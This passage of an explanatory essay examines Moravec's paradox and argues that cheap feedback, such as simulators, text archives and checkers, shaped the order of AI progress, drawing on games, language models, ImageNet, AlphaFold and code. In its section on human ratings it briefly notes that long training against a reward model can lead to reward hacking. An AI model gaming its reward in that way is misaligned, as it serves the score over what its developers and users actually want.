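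The match with Erdil's predictions is not independent evidence for them, because Schaal's instructions to the models used debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data and plumbing repairs as an example of one where the brain has a large advantage. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an older index of tasks that GPT-4 could speed up, but a language model helped produce that index too. Schaal's results are more useful where they conflict with Tomei and Klein Teeselink's RL Feasibility Index. Management is among Schaal's most exposed categories, while the RL Feasibility Index marks chief executives down because their work is hard to judge. Erdil's account would gain support if AI learned to run companies before it learned other work with clearer scores.

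### Narayanan's objections

In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, rejected the popular version of Moravec's paradox, which holds that whatever people find hard is easy for AI, and vice versa. Testing this claim would require rating a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for AI, then looking for a negative correlation. Narayanan wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had done this.

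Narayanan argues that the paradox seems true because researchers ignore two large groups of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines, so programmers solve such problems every day without anyone remarking on it. Predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers try. That leaves tasks such as playing football, which is easier for people, and searching the web, which is easier for machines. If each of the four groups contained 25 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be zero across all 100, but −1 if the two neglected groups were left out.

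Several papers from 2026 come close to the missing test, and they mostly point to a positive correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI models. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), this correlation, averaged over five kinds of puzzle, ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across three models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six cognitive tasks, and the tasks that are harder for children tend to be harder for models too. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand other people's minds, difficulty for people and for models also matches on most tasks.

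Many of the exceptions involve perception. In CogToM's perception tasks, two human experts agreed on every answer, but the models got fewer than 30% right. The models in LEVANTE-bench were very poor at mentally rotating shapes, and those in *Artificial Effort* (2026) added numbers perfectly but were weak at counting zeros. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) set visual tasks such as following a rope through a tangle. People got 96.1% right and the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs got between 24.7% and 50.6%. The researchers built this test around a suspected weakness, so the size of the gap is open to Narayanan's objection about selection. Still, the results fit the popular version of Moravec's claim much less well than the original, which only compared reasoning with perception and movement.

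Narayanan also denied that the paradox can predict which problems will be easy for AI. The best reply is that it has predicted this better than experts have. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Their median estimate, which varied with the region where they had studied, was 31 to 46 years until machines could replace surgeons and 80 to 124 years until they could replace AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the median chance of success within ten years was 55% for folding laundry and 5% for proving mathematical theorems. Anyone applying Moravec's paradox would have given theorem proving the higher chance.

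This success is modest because only 15 or 16 people answered each of the 2019 questions, the laundry forecast runs until 2029, and Erdil wrote after AlphaProof had already done well. The paradox has also misled people. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until neural networks running on GPUs greatly improved object recognition around 2012.

Since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, part of Narayanan's essay is no longer a reasonable description of mathematics. Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, and described reasoning that could replace human experts as still unsolved in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. But Narayanan also suggested that a lack of verifiers may be what limits AI reasoning, because a model can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which are good. Mathematics has a verifier,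 so the proof is consistent with this suggestion, which is close to the feedback explanation.

### Difficulty depends on the learner

People's sense of what is easy partly reflects practice they have forgotten. A comment on Erdil's essay points out that walking and using our hands seem effortless because nobody remembers learning them in the first few years of life. How hard a task is for an AI system also depends on its past training, so a task's N depends on the learner.

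Difficulty is only partly relative, though. In the *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* data, correlations between AI models averaged 0.60 to 0.72, about the same as those between the models and people. People and language models apparently struggle with many of the same puzzles, even though they are very different learners. But these correlations only compare puzzles of the same kind, such as one maze with another, so they don't show whether mazes are harder than laundry.

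The learner's prior also makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. A model pretrained on internet text will probably need fewer attempts to learn a programming task than a folding task, because the internet contains a huge amount of code and very little information about how a towel feels in the hand. A researcher who measures N after pretraining will conclude that programming is easier, but the difference may exist because examples of code were so easy to collect for pretraining. Separating the two explanations would require a learner that had seen equally little of both fields.

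### Simple rules and cheap simulators

Short, exact rules can make a task require little compute to simulate and also make it easier to learn. Physical tasks tend to have neither advantage. Moravec imagined a robot that would rehearse cooking beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen, and noted that the simulator would have to include the probable contents of the counters and the force needed to turn a tap. A programmer who supplied those details would already have solved part of the robot's problem.

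If simplicity lowers both N and c, nobody can divide the credit neatly between the two explanations. The logarithm of the total cost, N × c, is log N + log c, and the variance of that sum across fields is:

Var(log N) + Var(log c) + 2 Cov(log N, log c)

The last term, the covariance, is large when N and c rise and fall together. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is two powers of ten for N and three for c, with a correlation of 0.8. The three terms are then 4, 9 and 9.6. N alone accounts for 18% of the variance and c alone for 40%. The remaining 42% comes from the covariance and can't be assigned to either one alone.

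In some fields, simple rules do not make a task easy to learn. The rules of Go fit on a page, but 200 moves with 250 choices each give around 10^480 possible games. Computers could simulate Go with little computation for decades before any program played it well. Mathematics also has exact rules, yet the Riemann hypothesis remained open for 167 years. Object recognition is the opposite case. Nobody has written down exact rules for identifying a cat in a photograph, but neural networks were learning to recognise cats from labelled examples several years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

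## Games: fast simulators and what still held some games back

Programs can practice quickly in nearly every game that AI researchers have studied, yet they mastered those games decades apart. By 1995 TD-Gammon was playing backgammon almost as well as the world's best players, but programs did not master Go until 2016 or the board game Stratego until 2025. Games allow a better comparison than laundry and theorems do, because c is low for all of them while N varies. Some of the games that took longer gave beginners almost no successes to learn from, and others hid information from the players.

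### Why games suited machines

Board games challenge human experts, but a programmer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the result. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) gave this as the reason AI researchers had long treated board games as an ideal testing ground. The simulated game is also the real game, so a chess program trained in simulation faces no sim-to-real gap when it plays a person. As in noughts and crosses, the game can restart at once and the rules determine who won. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength, because a program wins about half its games against its own copy, and scores are most informative when success and failure are about equally likely.

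Software can turn exact rules into a fast simulator automatically. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for describing board games in a few lines that resemble English, along with software that converts each description into a simulator that runs on a GPU. On ten test games, Ludax was between 3 and 450 times as fast as an older system of the same kind.

Tesauro also noticed obstacles in other fields, where a share-trading program may have only a fixed amount of past data and a robot has to learn how its motor commands turn into movement. He concluded that researchers would at first make the best progress on problems they could simulate almost completely. Finn and Irpan made much the same point about reinforcement learning 23 years later. Tesauro's conclusion also complicates the feedback explanation, because researchers who followed it would have produced early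 successes in simulated fields partly by working on them first.

### How much practice the programs had

| Program | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, version with no expert knowledge built in | 200,000 games | Strong intermediate player |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 version | About 38 days of play for each game | Over 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 games |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 |
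| OpenAI Five, for Dota 2, 2019 | About 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions |
| AlphaStar, first version, 2019 | Up to 200 years of play for each agent | Beat two professionals |

TD-Gammon needed relatively little practice, partly because backgammon is well suited to learning. Simple rules, such as avoiding exposed pieces, are enough to beat a typical beginner, and Tesauro's network learned these in its first few thousand games. Because of the dice, a small change in the position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for the method, because a piece's value in those games depends much more on the pieces around it. Later versions of TD-Gammon added features designed by experts and had more practice. One lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

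AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Running enough games in parallel can make up for a slower simulator. If each game had taken an hour, playing them all on one board would have taken 559 years, but a thousand boards would have finished in less than seven months, and about 68,000 in the same three days.

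AlphaGo Zero relied on parallel copies. It spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, or about 80 seconds on a game of 200 moves. Playing the games one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so roughly 1,500 must have been running at once. The program spent almost all of the 0.4 seconds choosing the move, exploring 1,600 continuations with its neural network. Updating the board took a tiny fraction of that time, so a faster simulator would hardly have helped.

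However, running boards in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost. The imaginary hour-long games would take 4.9 million board-hours on any number of boards, and cost $4.9 million at a dollar an hour. The games also couldn't all be played at once, because the untrained network would then play every one at random.

The PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo runs only on consoles and in real time, so Sony's researchers couldn't speed up practice. Instead, they trained their program, Gran Turismo Sophy, on well over a hundred cars at once and collected about 45,000 hours of driving in under two weeks. A single car would have needed five years. In 2021, the program beat some of the world's best players.

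### Stratego and hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, while a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. The most successful poker programs used methods that need more computing as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so those methods were no use for Stratego.

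Hidden information makes self-play less reliable. In Go, a player can choose the move that leads to the best position, but in Stratego the value of a move also depends on how often the player would make it with different pieces, because an opponent soon sees through a bluff used too often. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate games in which no strategy beats all others. A program that learns to beat its own latest strategy may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving.

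DeepMind took on Stratego with a program called DeepNash, published in 2022. DeepNash beat most of its opponents on a games website, but by then the strongest players had largely left the site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked people who played it won. In 2025 a small university team succeeded with a program called Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe:

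| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Computing cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Cost per game | $0.0005 to $0.0008 | $0.00005 |

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, earned $100 for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to his play. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against other visitors.

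The improvement came from both N and c. Ataraxos needed about one thirty-fourth as many games as DeepNash, and each game was 11 to 17 times cheaper. DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would have cost about $270,000 at Ataraxos's cost per game, and Ataraxos's 163 million games would have cost $90,000 to $130,000 at DeepNash's. DeepMind could have afforded either. It had already paid for 34 times as many games without reaching the level of the best players, because DeepNash lacked a better way to learn.

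The main change in Ataraxos was to control how fast its strategy could shift during training. Early on, the program made large changes to its strategy, while a strong pull towards random play kept it from settling on one way of playing. Later, both the changes and the pull became smaller. Coordinating the two prevented the strategy from cycling as it can in rock-paper-scissors. A second neural network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program used those guesses during a match to play out possible continuations before each move. When Sokota and colleagues removed individual parts of the training method, such as gradually shrinking the changes, the program's strength changed markedly.

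Fast simulation still contributed. The team wrote a simulator that ran on GPUs and aimed for about 10 million board updates per second, because otherwise the project would have been too much for a university's computers. When a training run costs a few thousand dollars, researchers can also afford to repeat it while they search for a better method. The same approach produced the best programs so far for Barrage Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. Sokota and colleagues expect it to also work for other strategic problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, a condition that will matter for war games.

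N can vary almost as much as c even among board games, which bears on the premise that c varies more than N. DeepNash played 27,500 times as many games as the knowledge-free TD-Gammon, and neither reached the top human level. A robot demonstration costs about 119,000 times as much as an arcade game. DeepNash and TD-Gammon were different learners, so the ratio between their numbers of games is only a rough guide to how difficult the games are.

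### What a faster simulator buys

The browser game Generals.io gives a more direct measure of how much simulator speed matters. Each player spreads an army across a grid, sees only the squares next to their territory, and wins by capturing the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a new simulator that produces 42.8 million frames per second on one GPU, where a frame is one turn of one game. The previous simulator produced 8,800 frames per second on a machine with ordinary processors. The new one reached 684,000 on that same machine, so better software accounts for a factor of 78 and the GPU for another factor of 63.

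After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program was better than any human. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public site, and it beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It had no human games to copy and received a score only at the end of each game.

But replacing the old simulator with one 4,900 times as fast probably made training only three or four times as fast in one of the experiments. A GPU took about 9 seconds to play and learn from 262,144 frames, while the old simulator would have needed about 30 seconds just to produce them. Training ran at about 29,000 frames per second, less than a thousandth of the new simulator's top speed, because the neural network took up most of the time choosing every move and learning from the results. Once a simulator is much faster than the learner, speeding it up further does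 very little to shorten training.

Better methods can also reduce the time each round of learning takes. Straka and colleagues borrowed a filter from Ataraxos that discards positions where the choice of move mattered little, for instance because the game was already decided. With the strictest setting, which kept a quarter of the positions, the program completed twice as many rounds in a day. After 24 hours, programs trained with the filter were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than those trained without it. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Both groups learned about equally fast per frame, so the filter mostly reduced the time per frame. In Ataraxos, a similar filter also reduced the number of frames needed.

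Silver and colleagues tested the effect of network design in AlphaGo Zero by training four neural networks on the same fixed collection of games. A newer type of network improved the program by more than 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. These gains came from changes to the networks, without more games or faster simulation.

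### When the first success is too rare

A fast simulator doesn't help a program that never wins. When Straka and colleagues started training on the full version of Generals.io, where the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, the untrained program hardly ever found the opponent's base, so it won almost no games and had almost nothing to learn from. They solved this by starting with bases only 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance once the program won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and reached the real game's distance after five stages. The same problem occurs in training language models, where a group of attempts that all fail gives the model nothing to learn from.

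TD-Gammon avoided this difficulty by luck. Its first games were random and could last several thousand moves, but the dice and the mostly forward movement of the pieces ensured that somebody eventually won. Tesauro pointed out that in a game without dice, two random players might repeat the same moves forever and never produce a score.

Developers can also give points for progress towards a win. In another experiment on Generals.io, programs that received such points were rated on average 150 Elo higher than programs that did not after a day of training, but only 90 higher after two days. The final program trained without the extra points and had about ten times as much practice. A learner may need less of this help if it can practise fast enough, provided that it sometimes wins.

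Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known Atari game that stayed hard for AI programs despite plentiful practice. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and a wrong step is often fatal. DeepMind's 2015 program did well at many Atari games but scored zero at this one, even though its simulator was just as fast. In 2019 Go-Explore, a program from researchers at Uber, averaged more than 43,000 points, while a human expert had scored under 5,000. It kept a record of the places it had reached, reloaded the most promising ones and explored from there. The simulator could already reload saved positions, but earlier programs had not used this to make rare successes more common.

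NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, is harder to explore because the dungeon is different in every game and death is permanent. In a 2021 competition with a fast simulator, hand-written bots did much better than neural networks that had learned by practice. Another hand-written bot had finished the whole game in 2015, so a computer could win when people supplied the strategy. Language models did badly at first too. In BALROG, a 2024 test of language models, the best model on the *NetHack Learning Environment* was OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 1.57% progress through the game. Those models had not practised NetHack, so their scores reflect how little their general training had prepared them for it, not whether practice would have helped.

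### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of a better learner

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, designed them to require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The games are simple grids that take almost no computing power to run, but they were nearly impossible for language models when the rapid improvement of 2026 began. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* put GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, with the best models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

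Moves in these games did not get faster to simulate in the meantime, so the change must have come from the models. Smaller models still failed the same games that autumn. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November.

The best models also needed very little practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best score was 99.9% when its earlier reasoning stayed available between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. Both versions of the test used the same games, so the model's memory greatly affected how hard they were.

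This is strong evidence that a good prior can replace practice on a task, but easily obtained feedback may still have played a role. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of automatically scored problems, and some of that training probably transferred to the puzzles. We can't tell from the scores how much came from general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, nearly all of it for running the model, since the games cost almost nothing to run.

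Some systems have built their own simulators of the games. In a version of the test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote programs that modelled each game, searched for good moves and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records that a system called Tycho solved all of the public games for $2,986 in July 2026. Tycho could have a working model of a game built, test it against observations and then plan inside it. A learner that can do this doesn't need a programmer to supply the simulator, and it can try many plans for each move in the real game. The method suits ARC-AGI-3 because its games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, so a short program can reproduce them exactly.

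## Language: early success without a simulator

Language models learned to write fluent prose with no simulator of conversation and no automatic judge of good writing. GPT-3 wrote fluently in 2020, four years before AlphaProof's success with a proof checker. Simulators alone therefore did not set the order in which capabilities arrived. If they had, conversation should have come late, because a realistic simulator of it would have to imitate people. According to a broader version of the feedback explanation, feedback on language was easy to get because people had already written an enormous amount of text. A simple training method has the model predict each word of that text and checks the prediction against the actual word.

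### Feedback on every word

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The cat drank the milk". The training program gives the network the first four words, and the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program then looks up the next word in the text. If the network gave "milk" a probability of p, its loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1 in 4 gives a loss of 2 bits. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to make "milk" more likely after those four words, which makes the alternatives less likely.

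The same thing happens at every position in the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula, which adds up the losses:

loss = −Σ log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

With made-up probabilities, and each word counted as one token, the example works out like this:

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
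| The | cat | 1 in 512 | 9 bits |
| The cat | drank | 1 in 128 | 7 bits |
| The cat drank | the | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| The cat drank the | milk | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

The total is 24 bits. If training doubles all five probabilities, the loss falls to 19 bits. Nobody has to grade anything, and a network can keep lowering its loss only by learning grammar, facts and how people answer each other.

Learning language by trial and error would be far slower than learning it from text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrates this in *Bits per sample* with the phrase "The sky is". Text gives a network the next word, "blue", immediately. If the network had to guess, it would learn only that a guess such as "halcyon" or "serendipity" was wrong, and it might need around 100,000 guesses to reach "blue".

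Writing the text was the most laborious part of producing this feedback, and people had already done it for their own reasons. By one estimate, GPT-4 learned from roughly 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, which would take someone typing 40 words a minute without a break more than 350,000 years. Developers still had to collect and clean the text and pay for computing.

### How much one attempt can teach

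In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimated how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn at most that much from each token. As training proceeds, the model can predict much of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit for the whole attempt, which can take more than 10,000 tokens for a hard maths problem and perhaps a million for a long software task.

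The attempt supplies a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate of p, Patel gives the maximum as:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A page of 500 words is about 670 tokens, or 2,000 bits at Ord's rate, which allows a comparison:

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Attempts needed to match one page of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2,000 |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 14,000 |
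| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 175,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits | 94 million |

Even the 2,000 attempts in the first row would cost $15,000 at Mechanize's price of $7.50 per software attempt. Processing the page at the same price per token would cost one cent.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits. That is about two-thirds of a megabyte, smaller than many phone photos, yet the model became much better at mathematics.

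The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) answers that most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental wording, while a score for success concerns exactly what the developer wants. Ord and Patel had partly anticipated this answer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for it in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They let reinforcement learning change a model with 7.6 billion adjustable values through only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training it to copy worked solutions through the same 13 numbers raised accuracy to only 83%.

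But 26 bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must already have been able to solve most of these problems. Morris and colleagues note that it may have seen similar ones in pretraining. When a model starts further from the goal, recorded examples can be much more useful than practice. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models on diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Training on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score from 0.31 to 0.79, while 15 rounds of reinforcement learning left it at 0.31. Fifteen rounds is very few, so more might have helped.

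The blog post accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. A learner picking at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a given five-word sentence once in 10^25 attempts. Pretraining on recorded text first has to raise the success rate to a usable level, which a checker alone could not have done with any realistic amount of compute.

Developers can also get more training signal from each attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a small model learned to answer questions with a search tool. Giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact answers in all three repetitions, even when the final test counted only exact answers. A stronger model can provide more detailed feedback by grading every token of a weaker model's attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from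 the team behind the Qwen3 models, in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6% on a mathematics competition. Token-by-token grading reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, but it required a stronger model that had already been trained.

Richer feedback complicates the comparison between the two explanations because it reduces N, the number of attempts or examples a learner needs, even when the task stays the same. A low N may therefore reflect informative feedback rather than an easy task, so researchers comparing the difficulty of two tasks have to provide the same kind of feedback on both.

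Ord used a related argument to make a pessimistic forecast. In *How well does RL scale*, also from 2025, he read OpenAI's published charts as showing that 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning improved results about as much as letting the model think for 100 times as long. He concluded that the easy gains were nearly over. A reader objected that if reinforcement learning is less informative by a constant factor, every gain takes more computing, but later gains are no harder to get than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) added that the charts had few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and that better training methods can more than double the rate of improvement. Progress clearly did not stall, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported and the perfect score that ARC Prize recorded on ARC-AGI-3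 both followed about a year later. Developers haven't published how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

### Images and proteins

Image recognition also fits the broader claim. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that about 49,000 paid online workers in 167 countries sorted pictures over several years for ImageNet, the field's main training collection. The workers only had to say whether a picture showed, for example, a Burmese cat. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that several people checked each picture and that a later check of 1,500 pictures found five errors.

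This feedback was very cheap. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports that workers relabelling ImageNet took about 1.13 seconds per label and were paid $1.50 for looking through 480 pictures. They therefore earned about a third of a cent per picture, roughly one nine-hundredth of the price of a robot demonstration. Neural networks became good at recognising objects within a few years of ImageNet's release in 2009. The timing supports the feedback explanation, but GPUs were also making larger networks practical in those years, and researchers built ImageNet because they already wanted to work on object recognition.

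AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder test because its examples took so much work to produce. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out one shape in a laboratory took months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes simulating the physics as intractable even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold learned instead from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins. An early version then predicted around 350,000 more, and the final version trained on the most confident of these predictions as well as the laboratory results.

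In 2020 AlphaFold entered a blind competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8.

RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the US branch of the Protein Data Bank, assumes that determining one protein structure again would cost about $100,000 and puts the cost of replacing the whole archive in 2017 at $12 billion. On that basis, a training example for AlphaFold cost about 35,000 times as much as a robot demonstration. But DeepMind could download the archive for free. Biologists had determined the structures to understand diseases and design drugs, and from 1989 their journals increasingly required them to deposit the results (Berman and Burley, 2025, *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*). The relevant cost is what a developer has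 to pay to obtain an example, which was almost nothing for both proteins and prose. If production cost had determined the order instead, protein folding should have come long after towel folding.

The competition also shows how much the learning program matters. Every team could use the same free archive, so AlphaFold's large lead must have come mostly from something else. Jumper and colleagues credit a network designed around what biologists know about proteins, including the clues in related proteins from other species. The archive had reached 10,000 structures by 1999, but its growth alone had not produced a program this accurate.

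### Can the broader claim be refuted?

If the claim covers any easily obtained feedback, not just simulators, critics can object that it explains everything, because all learning needs information from somewhere. A defender can credit any success to a simulator, a checker or an archive, and blame any failure on poor feedback. The objection is fair when people invent the explanation afterwards. To make the claim testable, a forecaster must estimate how easy feedback is to get before the capability arrives, and count only sources that developers can already use. Someone could have done this for proteins in 2010, since the archive was free and growing.

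Stated that way, the broader claim still forbids several things:

- **Early mastery of a field with neither recordings nor a checker.** Perfume design is an example. There is no large archive of smells matched with people's opinions of them, and no instrument can measure whether a scent is beautiful. If AI had learned this before it learned to recognise photographs, the claim would be in serious trouble.
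- **Frequent cases of expensive feedback winning.** In pairs of tasks that a learner finds about equally hard, the one with the cheaper feedback should usually come first.
- **Price drops that rarely matter.** When a new archive or simulator makes feedback much cheaper, progress should usually speed up in the following years. Go and NetHack, where it took much longer, count against the claim, but it could survive a few such cases.

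Transfer from other training is the most troublesome loophole. The internet has text about almost everything, so a defender of the claim could credit any surprising ability to pretraining, including the success on ARC-AGI-3 with very little practice. A fair test would count such an ability against the claim unless the forecaster had named the related practice in advance. This rule matters more for language models than for earlier systems. Ord notes that pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and that even the developers did not know about some of the resulting abilities until the public found them.

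### Ratings from people

Predicting text teaches a model what people tend to write, including their mistakes, but not which of two answers is better. Developers of mathematics and coding models can often check an answer exactly. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that many other instructions have no single correct response to check against. For such instructions, developers have used human ratings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. These ratings made models more helpful, but they can't explain the models' fluency, because GPT-3 was already fluent by then.

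The method has three steps. First, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, which Liu and colleagues note is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Next, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

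Finally, the language model practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as its checker.

The ratings are noisy because people have different tastes and make mistakes. If A's score is one point higher than B's, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so more than a quarter of raters would choose B. If raters judged independently, a majority vote would need 11 of them to favour A 95% of the time. Rating is also slow. Reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace, and a checker that needed one second per answer could score 150 in that time.

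The reward model removes much of the delay, because developers pay for a limited number of ratings and can then use it to score as many attempts as they like. But it only imitates the raters, so long training against it can lead to reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers move further from those it gave before this stage. This reduces the risk but also limits how much the model can change. DeepSeek guarded against the same problem by using predicted preferences only at the end of training.

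## Code and mathematics: automatic checkers that waited for a capable learner

Programmers and mathematicians had automatic checkers for decades before AI could write good code or proofs. Compilers, which reject code that breaks the rules of a programming language, date from the 1950s. In 2005 mathematicians used a proof assistant to verify the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map. But the tools that helped people write code could still do little more than finish a word. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) starts its history of these tools with IntelliSense, a 1996 feature of Visual Basic that looked up the names a programmer might type next. Later statistical models made better suggestions but could not write several lines of new logic.

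In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. Software tests could have scored such programs long before, but earlier learners would have produced almost nothing that passed. At a success rate of 28.8%, a group of 16 attempts has a 99.6% chance of containing both a success and a failure for the learner to compare, while at a success rate of one in a million the chance is 0.0016%.

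### The missing prior

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the delay in an April 2025 essay, *The Second Half*. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and a prior, and Yao argues that researchers spent decades on the algorithm while neglecting the other two. OpenAI then turned to environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games, and later used World of Bits and Universe to try to turn websites and whole computers into games that a program could practise. The plan worked for Dota 2 and the robot hand. But the programs never came close to using a computer or navigating the web, and what they learned in one environment did not transfer to another.

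According to Yao, these programs lacked the prior knowledge that language pretraining later supplied. A program that starts from nothing learns that a "Submit" button sends a form only after clicking it by chance, while a model trained on millions of web pages can already predict fairly well what the button does.

Pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games, and it needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer that skill to a new one. People do better because they can think before they act, for example by realizing that a dungeon is dangerous and they should find a weapon first. Yao therefore wanted models to reason in words before choosing a move. In theory this should make learning harder, because it adds an unlimited number of possible thoughts, none of which changes anything in the game. Yao compares it to adding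 endless empty boxes to a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. Reasoning helps anyway, and Yao suggests this is because pretraining has already taught the model which thoughts tend to be useful, but acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete.

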